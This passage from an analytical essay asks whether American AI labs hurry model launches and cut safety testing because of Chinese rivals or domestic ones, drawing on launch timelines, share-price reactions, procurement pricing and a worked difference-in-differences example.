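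| Month | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|
| **Jan 2025** | o3-mini (31) | DeepSeek R1 (20) |
| **Feb** | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24) | |
| **Apr** | o3 (16) | Qwen3 (29) |
| **May** | Claude Opus 4 (22) | DeepSeek R1 update (28) |
| **Jun** | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version (17) | |
| **Jul** | | Qwen3 update (25), GLM-4.5 (28) |
| **Aug** | Claude Opus 4.1 (5), GPT-5 (7) | |
| **Sep** | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29) | Qwen3-Max (24), GLM-4.6 (30) |
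| **Nov** | GPT-5.1 (13), Gemini 3 Pro (18), Claude Opus 4.5 (24) | Kimi K2 Thinking (6) |
| **Dec** | GPT-5.2 (11) | DeepSeek V3.2 (1), GLM-4.7 (22) |
| **Jan 2026** | | Kimi K2.5 (27) |
| **Feb** | Claude Opus 4.6 (5), GPT-5.3-Codex (5), Gemini 3.1 Pro (19) | GLM-5 (11), Qwen 3.5 (16) |
| **Mar** | GPT-5.4 (5) | Qwen 3.6 Plus (31) |
| **Apr** | Claude Opus 4.7 (16), GPT-5.5 (23) | GLM-5.1 (7), Kimi K2.6 (20), Qwen 3.6 Max (20), DeepSeek V4 (24) |
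| **May** | Gemini 3.5 Flash (19), Claude Opus 4.8 (28) | Qwen3.7-Max (19) |
| **Jun** | Claude Fable 5 (9) | GLM-5.2 (16) |
| **Jul** | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 (24) | Kimi K3 (16) |
| **Sep** | Claude Fable 5.1 (1), GPT-6 Astra (3), Claude Opus 5.5 (22) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (10) |
| **Oct** | Gemini 4 Argon | Kimi K3.1 Pro (by 24) |
| **Nov** | Claude Fable 5.2 (9), Gemini 4 Carbon (10), GPT-6.2 Astra (17) | Qwen4-Max (16) |

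The count below is of American launches that came one to seven days after a rival's. It covers only August 2025 to June 2026, because the list includes just a selection of leading models for the other months. Within that period, a model from either country is listed if its Epoch score beat its lab's previous best or came within a point of it. A stronger "Pro" version counts as part of the model it is based on.

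| Lab | Launches | Followed another of the three US labs | Followed a Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 6 | 2 (GPT-5, GPT-5.5) | 2 (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5) |
| **Anthropic** | 7 | 1 (Opus 4.5) | 1 (Sonnet 4.5) |
| **Google** | 3 | 1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 1 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| **Total** | 16 | 4 | 4 |

This count does not show that any launch caused another. At these launch rates, chance alone would produce about three domestic matches and four Chinese ones. The totals exclude two pairs of same-day launches: Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.3-Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash with Qwen3.7-Max.

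Excluding same-day launches, the median American launch came 19 days after the latest launch by another of the three American labs and 9 days after the latest Chinese launch. The Chinese gap would probably be shorter even by chance, because each American lab has four Chinese rivals on the list but only two American ones.

The tie also depends on counting Chinese models that were well behind the frontier. If a model had to score within five points of the best one available on its release day, all four domestic matches would remain but only one Chinese match would, GPT-5.1's launch a week after Kimi K2 Thinking. This stricter count is weaker evidence for domestic rivalry than it seems, because Kimi K2 Thinking was the only Chinese model in those eleven months to come that close, so American labs had almost no Chinese launches to follow.

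A longer list of launches would include more coincidences. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta launched between January and 18 November 2026, or about one a week.

### DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini

Statements by the people who choose launch dates can be better evidence than the dates. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Altman posted on X that the model was impressive, particularly for its price. He said that having a new competitor was invigorating and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". On 31 January, OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small model trained to reason through problems step by step.

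Altman's post is direct evidence that a Chinese launch affected OpenAI's plans, or at least how he presented them. But R1 does not seem to have brought forward the release of o3-mini. OpenAI had said in December 2024 that it planned to launch the model around the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman wrote that the final version was ready and would ship in about two weeks. It shipped exactly two weeks later. Altman did not name the releases he meant, so he may have brought others forward.

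The post also suggests a commercial reason for hurrying. According to Taboga, DeepSeek charged $0.55 for a million input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and $2.19 for a million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for the same amounts with o1-preview. An open-weight model at DeepSeek's price would have threatened OpenAI's sales whichever country it came from. But Altman was addressing the public, including his customers, and might have stressed security to a different audience.

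Taboga describes the open-weight models that American companies released after R1 as partly a response to open Chinese competition. OpenAI's main one, gpt-oss-120b, came out on 5 August 2025, more than six months after R1, so a test with a seven-day window would not connect the two. But a change in what OpenAI gives away is arguably a larger reaction than moving a launch by a week.

### The "code red" before GPT-5.2

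Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and the model took first place on Epoch's index. On 1 December Altman told staff in a memo that OpenAI was in a "code red" to improve ChatGPT and would postpone other work, including advertising. The Wall Street Journal and other outlets reported the memo and presented it as a response to Google. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch scored GPT-5.2 at 153.8 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.4, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

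The Verge reported before the launch that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved it up because of pressure from Google. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products, told reporters that the model had been in development for many months and that the code red was not why it was released that week. Both accounts could be largely true. OpenAI cannot have started GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3, but it could have cut a couple of weeks from the end of the project, which would match The Verge's report.

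Launch dates alone would have pointed to the wrong rival for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December, the same day as Altman's memo and ten days before GPT-5.2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also came out closer to GPT-5.2 than Gemini 3 Pro did. Matching each launch to the most recent one before it would have classed GPT-5.2 as a reply to DeepSeek, while the seven-day count does not class it as a reply to any launch.

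The code red is also easier to interpret than Altman's post about R1. Google was taking users from ChatGPT, OpenAI's main consumer product, and Google is American, so fear of foreign power can hardly explain the alarm. The case shows that a domestic rival can change OpenAI's priorities within weeks. A Chinese rival might have had as much effect, but no Chinese model had yet threatened ChatGPT's position in the same way.

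### Clusters of launches in 2026

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex. Neither lab could have built its model in response to the other's launch, but either could have chosen the date after hearing of the other's plans. The timing could also be a coincidence. If both labs had picked working days at random, they would have had about a 16% chance of sharing at least one launch date between August 2025 and June 2026.

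The products are stronger evidence of domestic rivalry than the date is. Anthropic and OpenAI were competing hardest in coding. Axios credits much of Anthropic's rise to its coding tool and reports that OpenAI's Codex was rapidly closing the gap. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 nine days earlier, but no public evidence connects it with either launch.

Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 eight days later. Opus 5 overtook Kimi K3 on the index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Google also released new models in this period, including Gemini 3.6 Flash. This is the best-known case of American labs appearing to respond to a Chinese lab, but there are several other explanations.

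Anthropic was already due to release a new Opus. The previous intervals between versions were 73, 70 and 42 days, so any release date from 9 July to 9 August would have fitted the pattern. Opus 5 came 57 days after Opus 4.8. Anthropic also did not need Opus 5 to regain a lead over Moonshot, because Claude Fable 5 already scored higher than Kimi K3.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a different reason for the launch of Opus 5. Fable 5 had left the future of the Opus line uncertain, and Opus 5 addressed some of the complaints about Fable. Anthropic advertised Opus 5 as nearly as intelligent as Fable 5 at half the price. It cost the same as Opus 4.8, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Moonshot charged $3 and $15 for Kimi K3, so if Anthropic was trying to match that model, it was not doing so on price.

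Moonshot also temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of the launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity, which gave customers a practical reason to stay with American labs. Anthropic may still have hurried, but only if it had a model ready or nearly ready for release. Taboga's caution that no public evidence confirms a reserve of finished models applies here too.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The next day, Parekh (2026) wrote in *‘New and Improved’ in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google. ARD #154* that all three big American labs were shipping or teasing upgrades that week. AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5.1 first and Astra second.

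The order of the launches does not show who was reacting to whom. OpenAI had discussed the unreleased Astra publicly in early August, so Anthropic knew it was coming and could have tried to launch first. OpenAI had a separate reason to be careful with the date, because Astra was its first model to reach the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity risk, and access was limited at first. The voting website Arena has an entry for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max labelled "0902", according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). If the label is a date, a version of this Chinese model also appeared in the middle of that week's American launches.

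Three weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. Saini and Wang, reporting for Reuters, wrote that the company was trying to keep pace with OpenAI after Astra. They also noted that Amodei had recently called on developers to slow the release of new capabilities. This is an informed interpretation by journalists who cover the company, but they do not quote Anthropic giving that reason. Opus 5.5 came 60 days after Opus 5, again within the usual interval.

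In November, the three American labs all launched flagships within nine days. Whether Google or Anthropic appears to have moved first depends on which date is used for Google's launch. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース8選* (2026) reports that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October but at first gave access only to selected cybersecurity teams. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, twelve days after Google's announcement and one day before general access to Gemini 4 Carbon began.

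Chinese launches raise the same difficulty. Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3.1 Pro by 24 October and planned to release its weights by 4 November, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. If Moonshot kept to that plan, Fable 5.2 launched within a week of the weights' release but more than a week after the hosted model opened. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen4-Max entered limited preview on 11 November and became generally available on 16 November. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra the next day.

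The timing of GPT-6.2 Astra's launch suggests that OpenAI was responding to Alibaba, but the model's price suggests that it was responding to Anthropic. On 9 November, Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Eight days later, OpenAI made the same cut, from $10 and $50 for the previous Astra to $8 and $40 for the new one. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max cost $1.50 and $4.50. OpenAI and Anthropic may have had similar costs, but their identical prices both before and after the cut suggest that OpenAI sets Astra's price with Anthropic's flagship in mind.

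OpenAI claimed in its announcement that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost, under conditions that OpenAI chose, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026). Anthropic's comparisons for Fable 5.2 included Gemini 4 Carbon. Meta compared its small model Muse Ember with Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026).

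Chinese labs also compare their models with American ones. Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. According to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, Alibaba compared Qwen4-Max with Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic had replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 a week before Qwen4-Max became generally available, so Alibaba had probably prepared its comparison earlier and was not responding to Fable 5.2.

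Unlike launch dates, these comparisons show whose customers a lab hopes to win. But labs also have reason to compare themselves with the leaders, and American models were ahead. In Arena's overall ranking for late November, American labs held all of the top ten places and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, came 22nd. Qwen4-Max came ninth in the separate ranking for building websites. American labs may ignore Chinese models in their marketing because few of their customers consider them, or because the labs would rather not draw attention to much cheaper models.

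### How investors reacted to R1 and Kimi K3

Share prices are separate evidence of who competes with whom. Taboga compared price changes around the releases of R1 and Kimi K3, measuring from the close on the first day of each event window to the close on the last. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares, so for them he used futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges.

| | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
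|---|---|---|
| **S&P 500** | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| **Nasdaq 100** | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| **Nvidia** | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| **Alphabet** | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| **Meta** | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| **OpenAI futures** | No figure | −5.0% |
| **Anthropic futures** | No figure | −1.8% |
| **Zhipu** | No figure | −35.1% |
| **MiniMax** | No figure | −17.1% |
| **Alibaba** | +2.9% | −0.7% |

The overall market fell by almost the same amount after R1 and Kimi K3, but different companies suffered most. Taboga's explanation is that R1 changed investors' expectations about costs. If DeepSeek could train a model of that quality as cheaply as it claimed, AI companies might need fewer chips, so investors sold Nvidia. Kimi K3 was closer to American models in price, and it mainly gave customers another supplier. That was worst for companies that sold similar models and had no other large business. Zhipu had offered the highest-scoring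 open-weight model until then, and MiniMax had a similar niche. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open-weight models but have many other sources of income, and their shares barely moved.

The contrast between the two episodes is less certain than it appears. Zhipu and MiniMax have no figures for January 2025, so nobody can tell whether R1 would have hurt them as much as Kimi K3 did. Both windows fell in an earnings season. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Taboga does not try to separate these influences and warns that the declines are not even an upper limit on either model's effect. The futures on OpenAI and Anthropic may also be thinly traded, which would make their prices less informative.

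A fall of 35% is still hard to attribute to general market conditions when the S&P 500 lost 1.5%. Investors apparently thought that Moonshot's closest competitors were other Chinese labs, and that American labs were less exposed. Björkegren's findings on bond markets are compatible with this. Long-term American yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the median release of a closed model and rose by about as much around the median open-weight release. Among open-weight models, whether the developer was Chinese made no meaningful difference. However, he left out launches by Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax.

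Neither study can show why a lab acts as it does. Investors were estimating profits, so a fund manager's decision to sell Zhipu because of Kimi K3 is not evidence of what Anthropic's leaders fear. Those leaders may worry about Chinese military uses of AI that don't affect their company's revenue. They may also take a Chinese rival more seriously than investors do, because they know more about the technology.

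American labs had a growing commercial reason to watch Chinese launches. Taboga estimates that closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI handled 64% of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, in the week R1 came out, and 23% in the week after Kimi K3's launch. Their traffic grew almost fortyfold between those weeks, so they were losing share of a much larger market, and OpenRouter's users are probably more willing to switch than most businesses. Still, a quick American reply to a Chinese model is harder to interpret as geopolitical in 2026 than in early 2025, because the Chinese model is more likely to be taking customers.

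## How labs behave where no Chinese rival exists

An American lab that responds to a Chinese launch may be defending its sales, its country or both. One way to separate these motives is to look at times and markets where the lab has no Chinese competitor. If it hurries there too, Chinese competition is not needed to explain its haste. In the notation used earlier, such cases come closest to showing $T(1,0)$, how long a lab tests a model when it has domestic rivals but no Chinese ones.

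If labs rush even where no Chinese rival exists, that shows domestic rivalry can cause haste, but Chinese rivalry could still add to it. A lab that would test a model for three weeks without Chinese rivals might test it for only two with them.

### Before Chinese labs caught up

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when no Chinese company offered a comparable chatbot. According to a Forbes account quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI's leaders had shelved the chatbot that autumn to focus on more specialised products. They changed their minds in November, after those products had failed to catch on inside the company and while image generators such as Stable Diffusion were attracting attention. The New York Times later reported that some people at OpenAI had also worried that rival companies would release chatbots first.

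Google reacted within weeks. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, draws on internal documents and 18 current and former employees. They said Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022 and decided the public might forgive flaws in products labelled as experiments. Google scores its products for readiness, and Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, suggested a fairness score of 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch, though child safety would still need 100%. In March 2023, according to people familiar with the matter, she overruled members of her team who thought Google's chatbot, Bard, was not ready and could cause harm. Gennai says she added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority.

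Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft, OpenAI's backer, had planned to unveil Bing Chat, a version of its search engine that used OpenAI's technology, according to Search Engine Land. Google had about 93% of the search market and Bing slightly over 3%, according to Bove's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (2023). Nadella said he hoped Google would respond, adding, "I want people to know that we made them dance." He later called this "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). He had become less optimistic about beating Google, but this didn't change his reason for trying.

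According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper in 2023 that praised Anthropic for delaying a product and avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. The paper displeased Altman. It came from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, and is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that carry a penalty for the sender if it does not follow through. Domestic rivalry evidently tempted labs to rush in 2023 but did not force them to.

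People involved in OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 talked about Google, although Chinese labs had narrowed the gap by then. *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) cites sources who said OpenAI scheduled the launch for 13 May to draw attention away from the new AI features it knew Google would present at its developer conference the next day. Safety teams had nine days for their assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day. They asked Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time, but she said the date could not change. OpenAI disputes this account and says only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

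Some of the story does not depend on Fortune's sources. The Washington Post, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted, reported that testers compressed the evaluations for catastrophic risks into one week, and that OpenAI invited staff to the launch party before those tests had begun. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the Post that a week was sufficient, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". He also said that if the results had been alarming, OpenAI would have launched an earlier version that the team had already tested. An OpenAI representative therefore confirmed the haste, but the claim that Google caused it rests on anonymous sources and a suggestive date.

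A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman pushed for a quick release of OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, largely to show potential investors that OpenAI still led the field. The company was then trying to raise as much as $7 billion. Two members of its board's safety committee said the release had demonstrated rigorous evaluations. If the source is right, fundraising was enough to hurry the launch, even without a competing product to beat to market.

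Fast releases were already normal seven months before DeepSeek R1. Anthropic had just launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a month after GPT-4o. In *Anthropic’s rivalry with OpenAI heats up with its claim new Claude AI* (Goldman, 2024), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said she would be a little surprised if such rapid iteration did not continue across the companies.

### A market closed to Chinese models

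The US government buys AI, but Chinese labs have almost no chance of selling it any. By August 2025, several departments had blocked DeepSeek on their devices, although no single law kept every Chinese model out of every agency. Trade rules also generally keep Chinese products off the list of pre-negotiated contracts run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. Congress has since ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems, through the defence act for fiscal year 2026.

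American labs nonetheless competed in this market by charging almost nothing. On 6 August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to executive branch agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Six days later Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Google followed on 21 August, charging 47 cents per agency for Gemini, and in September xAI charged 42 cents for Grok. These price differences were too small to affect an agency's choice, but matching or slightly undercutting the previous offer let each company announce the best deal and kept its rivals from becoming the default supplier.

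The offers have two other possible explanations. The GSA was negotiating with all the labs at once and pressing suppliers for government-wide discounts, so the labs could have made similar offers at similar times because they shared a buyer. A lab might also give its models away because it wanted a stronger American state. Amodei justified Anthropic's offer this way, saying that American leadership in AI required government institutions to have the most capable and secure tools. Either patriotism or the hope of lucrative renewals could lead a lab to charge little, so the low price doesn't show which motive it had. The price does rule out the possibility that the labs were defending these particular sales against cheap Chinese models.

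Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai think Anthropic's government work is commercially motivated. They cite the Claude Gov models it introduced for national security customers in June 2025 and the Defense Department contract it won in July, and argue that its reputation for safety strengthens its market position. A weakness of this argument is that it infers Anthropic's motive from the fact that the company benefits. The analysts are also observers from a rival country and have no access to Anthropic's deliberations.

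More direct evidence of haste than prices came on 27 February 2026, when the Trump administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military uses. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Altman later said that the company should not have rushed the announcement and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", but maintained that he had been trying to calm the dispute. Whatever his reason, no Chinese lab could have taken Anthropic's place.

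### A capability no Chinese lab had

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page safety report on Claude Mythos Preview but did not put the model on general sale. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic had concluded a broad release would be irresponsible because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic instead gave selected technology partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences before less careful organisations had anything similar. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step break-in to a computer network in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser.

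How long Anthropic could expect to have no Chinese equivalent depends on the Chinese lag. Researchers usually measure this by taking a score $s$ on some test and finding the delay between the first American model and the first Chinese model to reach it:

$$L(s)=t_{\text{China}}(s)-t_{\text{US}}(s).$$

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so a Chinese model that first matched its score in late April 2026 would be about eight and a half months behind.

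| Source | Estimate | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| **Epoch AI** | 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 | Chinese and American models on Epoch's index since 2023 |
| **US Commerce Department, May 2026** | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier |
| **UK AI Security Institute, December 2025** | Roughly 4 to 8 months | Open-weight and closed models, whatever their country |

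The Commerce Department's figure comes from Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. The British figure is only a rough guide to China, because it includes open models from other countries and leaves out closed Chinese ones. These estimates predate Kimi K3 and may overstate the present gap. But a lag measured between public releases can also understate the gap, because it misses models that American labs haven't released publicly. For example, a comparison of models on general sale in May 2026 would have left out Mythos Preview.

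Landolt and colleagues model the decision to restrict such a release. The lab first chooses how long to give defenders exclusive access. A defender then races to patch vulnerabilities before an attacker exploits them. Both get the new model if the lab releases it publicly at once, and both keep the old one if the lab withholds it. Early access for defenders alone gives the defender a better model than the attacker has, which helps because a patch takes longer to test and install than an attack takes to prepare. The lab's payoff is the defender's welfare minus the cost of delaying the public release. In the calibrated model, a period of restricted access maximises both the lab's payoff and the defender's welfare.

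The model includes only one lab, so it has no race, but it shows how a competitor would change the effects of delay. If a competitor were about to sell an equally good AI system, each week of delay would cost the lab more. If that system were open to everyone, delay would also protect defenders less. Both effects would be the same whether the competitor was American or Chinese, and the American competitor was much closer to having such a system.

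OpenAI responded partly by restricting access to some models. A week after Anthropic's announcement, it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted security professionals. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice of an article in TIME, also lists GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for biological research, as restricted. But on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale with safeguards against misuse. The UK AI Security Institute found it about as capable as Mythos Preview at cybersecurity tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* criticised a system in which outside testers may be unable to verify that a model is safe and the company can ignore them, but acknowledged that OpenAI's updated safeguards might be sound.

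On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* calls it significantly more capable than previous releases and reports that the US government ordered restrictions on it within days.

This sequence fits both motives. Anthropic could wait in April whether it was worried chiefly about China or about OpenAI, because it was months ahead of Chinese labs and OpenAI had not yet caught up. The two motives would favor different choices after 23 April, when OpenAI had caught up and Chinese labs apparently had not. If Anthropic had shortened its restricted period at that point, domestic rivalry would be the likelier reason, but no public evidence shows that it did. OpenAI's decision is somewhat more informative. It sold a model with these abilities to the public while Chinese labs were probably still months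 away from one, so it was not responding to a Chinese product.

### The same test in China

The reverse case is mainland China, where labs face limited American competition because the leading American models are not on general sale. In May 2024, some Chinese developers still reached OpenAI's models through intermediaries, certain businesses could use them through Microsoft, and anyone could download Meta's open-weight Llama. But for most domestic customers, Chinese labs competed mainly with one another.

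That month they fought a price war. DeepSeek began it on 6 May with its V2 model, which cost 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. Zhipu cut the price of one of its smaller models from 5 yuan to 1. On 15 May ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its main Doubao model at 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and claimed this was 99.3% below the industry's usual price. On 21 May Alibaba cut the input price of its Qwen-Long model from 20 yuan to 0.5. Baidu made two of its models free within hours, and Tencent made one free the next day.

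DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview that summer that he had not meant to start a price war. His company had found a cheaper way to run its models and priced them slightly above cost. He thought ByteDance's cut had forced the other large companies to follow, and they were losing money because their costs were higher than his. He had an interest in portraying his competitors as less efficient, but Baidu cut its price to zero within hours of Alibaba's announcement, which a sudden fall in its costs is unlikely to explain.

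The price war shows that companies in this industry will sacrifice revenue to keep up with domestic rivals, in a market where the leading foreign companies are largely absent. It is weaker evidence about safety testing, and Chinese technology companies often fought ruinous price wars in businesses such as food delivery and ride-hailing long before they sold AI. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent also sell cloud computing, so a free model could bring in cloud customers. Google can do the same, but OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer other products to sell.

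### Separating a Chinese effect from a general trend

The cases so far show labs rushing where they had no Chinese rival. To find out whether Chinese rivals make labs rush more, researchers need a comparison over time. A standard method, difference-in-differences, measures how much a group exposed to some event changed and how much an unexposed group changed, then subtracts one change from the other.

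Suppose a lab sells some products that acquire Chinese competitors during 2025 and others that don't. The figures below are invented.

| Average testing before launch | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Products with new Chinese rivals** | 60 days | 20 days | −40 |
| **Products without Chinese rivals** | 60 days | 30 days | −30 |

Someone who looked only at the first group would blame the Chinese companies for all 40 lost days. But the lab also cut 30 days from products that no Chinese company was competing with, so something else was shortening its tests. The estimated effect of the Chinese rivals is

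$$(20-60)-(30-60)=-10\ \text{days}.$$

Only 10 of the 40 days can be attributed to the Chinese rival. The other 30 might be due to domestic competition or to something harmless, such as faster testing software.

This conclusion assumes that testing time would have fallen equally in both groups if the Chinese rivals had never appeared. Nobody can observe that, but the assumption would look reasonable if testing times in the two groups had changed by similar amounts for several years beforehand. If products in the first group had already been losing ten days of testing a year relative to the others, the estimate of ten days might just be the old trend continuing.

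Chinese companies tend to enter the busiest parts of the market, such as chatbots and coding tools, where American competition is also growing fastest. If the added American competition in those products accounted for 6 of the 10 days, Chinese competition would account for only 4 days.

The subtraction can also err in the other direction. If a Chinese launch alarms the whole company, managers might shorten testing everywhere, including for products without Chinese rivals, and the subtraction would then remove part of the effect it was supposed to measure. If this alarm explained 5 of the 30 days, the true effect on the exposed products would be 15 days. Fear of losing national power would probably spread through a company more than fear of losing customers for one product, so the method is better at detecting Chinese competition for sales than concern about China itself.

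### OpenAI's shortened testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models. GPT-4 had six months of testing before its launch in March 2023. According to Windows Central, a tester said some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months, so testing for just days could miss similar problems.

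Accounts of the report disagree about which rivals led OpenAI to rush its safety testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says OpenAI wanted to keep pace with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* names the same three companies. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) emphasises open-weight models from companies like DeepSeek. DeepSeek R1 had come out less than three months earlier, so it was an easy explanation.

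Comparing GPT-4 with o3, the model OpenAI was then preparing, cannot settle the disagreement, because much else changed in those two years. ChatGPT had become a mass-market product, xAI had been founded, and Google had recovered from its slow start. OpenAI was also releasing more models, some of them built on earlier ones it had already examined. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. A writer who relies on a before-and-after comparison attributes the combined effect of all these changes to whichever cause they have in mind. Blaming Chinese rivals for the full 40 days in the invented example is the same mistake.

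GPT-4o's testers already had a deadline of about a week in May 2024, eight months before DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek's success therefore cannot have started the pressure to shorten testing, though it may have increased it.

Even the sequence from six months to a week to a few days mixes different kinds of testing. The six months for GPT-4 refer to the work of its "red team", outside specialists who tried to break the model (Financial Times, 2023). The week for GPT-4o refers to a newer set of tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) dates that model's outside red-teaming from early March to late June 2024, so it had run for about ten weeks by the launch and continued afterwards. Outside red-teaming before launch therefore fell from about six months for GPT-4 to about ten weeks for GPT-4o, which is still a large drop but much smaller than one from six months to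 a week.

A proper test would need the number of days each kind of testing took for each OpenAI product, before and after January 2025. It would also need products that Chinese models could not replace, such as those for classified government networks. There are few of these, and they have their own security requirements, so the comparison might be rough even with full access to OpenAI's records.

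### Rivals that labs expect

The main objection to all these comparisons is that a lab can race against a competitor that has not arrived yet. American executives were talking about Chinese AI long before R1, and Altman warned intelligence officials about it in 2017. If OpenAI expected a strong Chinese lab to appear by 2025, fear of China could have hurried it in 2023. A difference-in-differences estimate would then understate the effect of Chinese competition, because part of the reaction would fall in the "before" period.

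The objection is strongest for slow decisions. A data centre takes years to build, so a lab that waited until a Chinese competitor matched it before ordering one would be too late. A sensible company might also start training a model sooner because of a rival it expects in two years.

The geopolitical explanation is much weaker for the last days before a launch. Moving GPT-4o from the Tuesday of Google's conference to the Monday could not have affected a race against a country that was months behind. The same is true of Google's announcement of Bard the day before Microsoft's event. Fear of a rival should also ease when that rival suffers a setback. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, which gave American labs reason to expect Chinese competition later than they had before, yet the scramble over ChatGPT began the following month. This is only suggestive,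 since the restrictions may also have persuaded some executives that a contest with China was under way.

Anthropic argues that close Chinese competition would make labs skimp on safety. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), *2028* adds that governments might then hesitate to impose stricter rules. Both claims may well be true, but Google and OpenAI cut corners in 2023 and early 2024, according to their employees, when the American lead was comfortable. A larger lead over China might remove one source of pressure and still leave enough domestic pressure to make labs rush about as much.

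Executives often describe commercial and geopolitical pressure together. *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (Axios, 2026) cites a warning from Google DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis about "race conditions", which Axios explains as pressure to outpace rivals or rival nations. A lab's internal forecasts would help to separate the two. If managers hurried more whenever they began to expect a Chinese lab to catch up sooner, that expectation was affecting them. It probably wasn't if their schedules changed only when Google or Anthropic was about to launch.

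## Which rivals labs name when they explain why they cannot slow down

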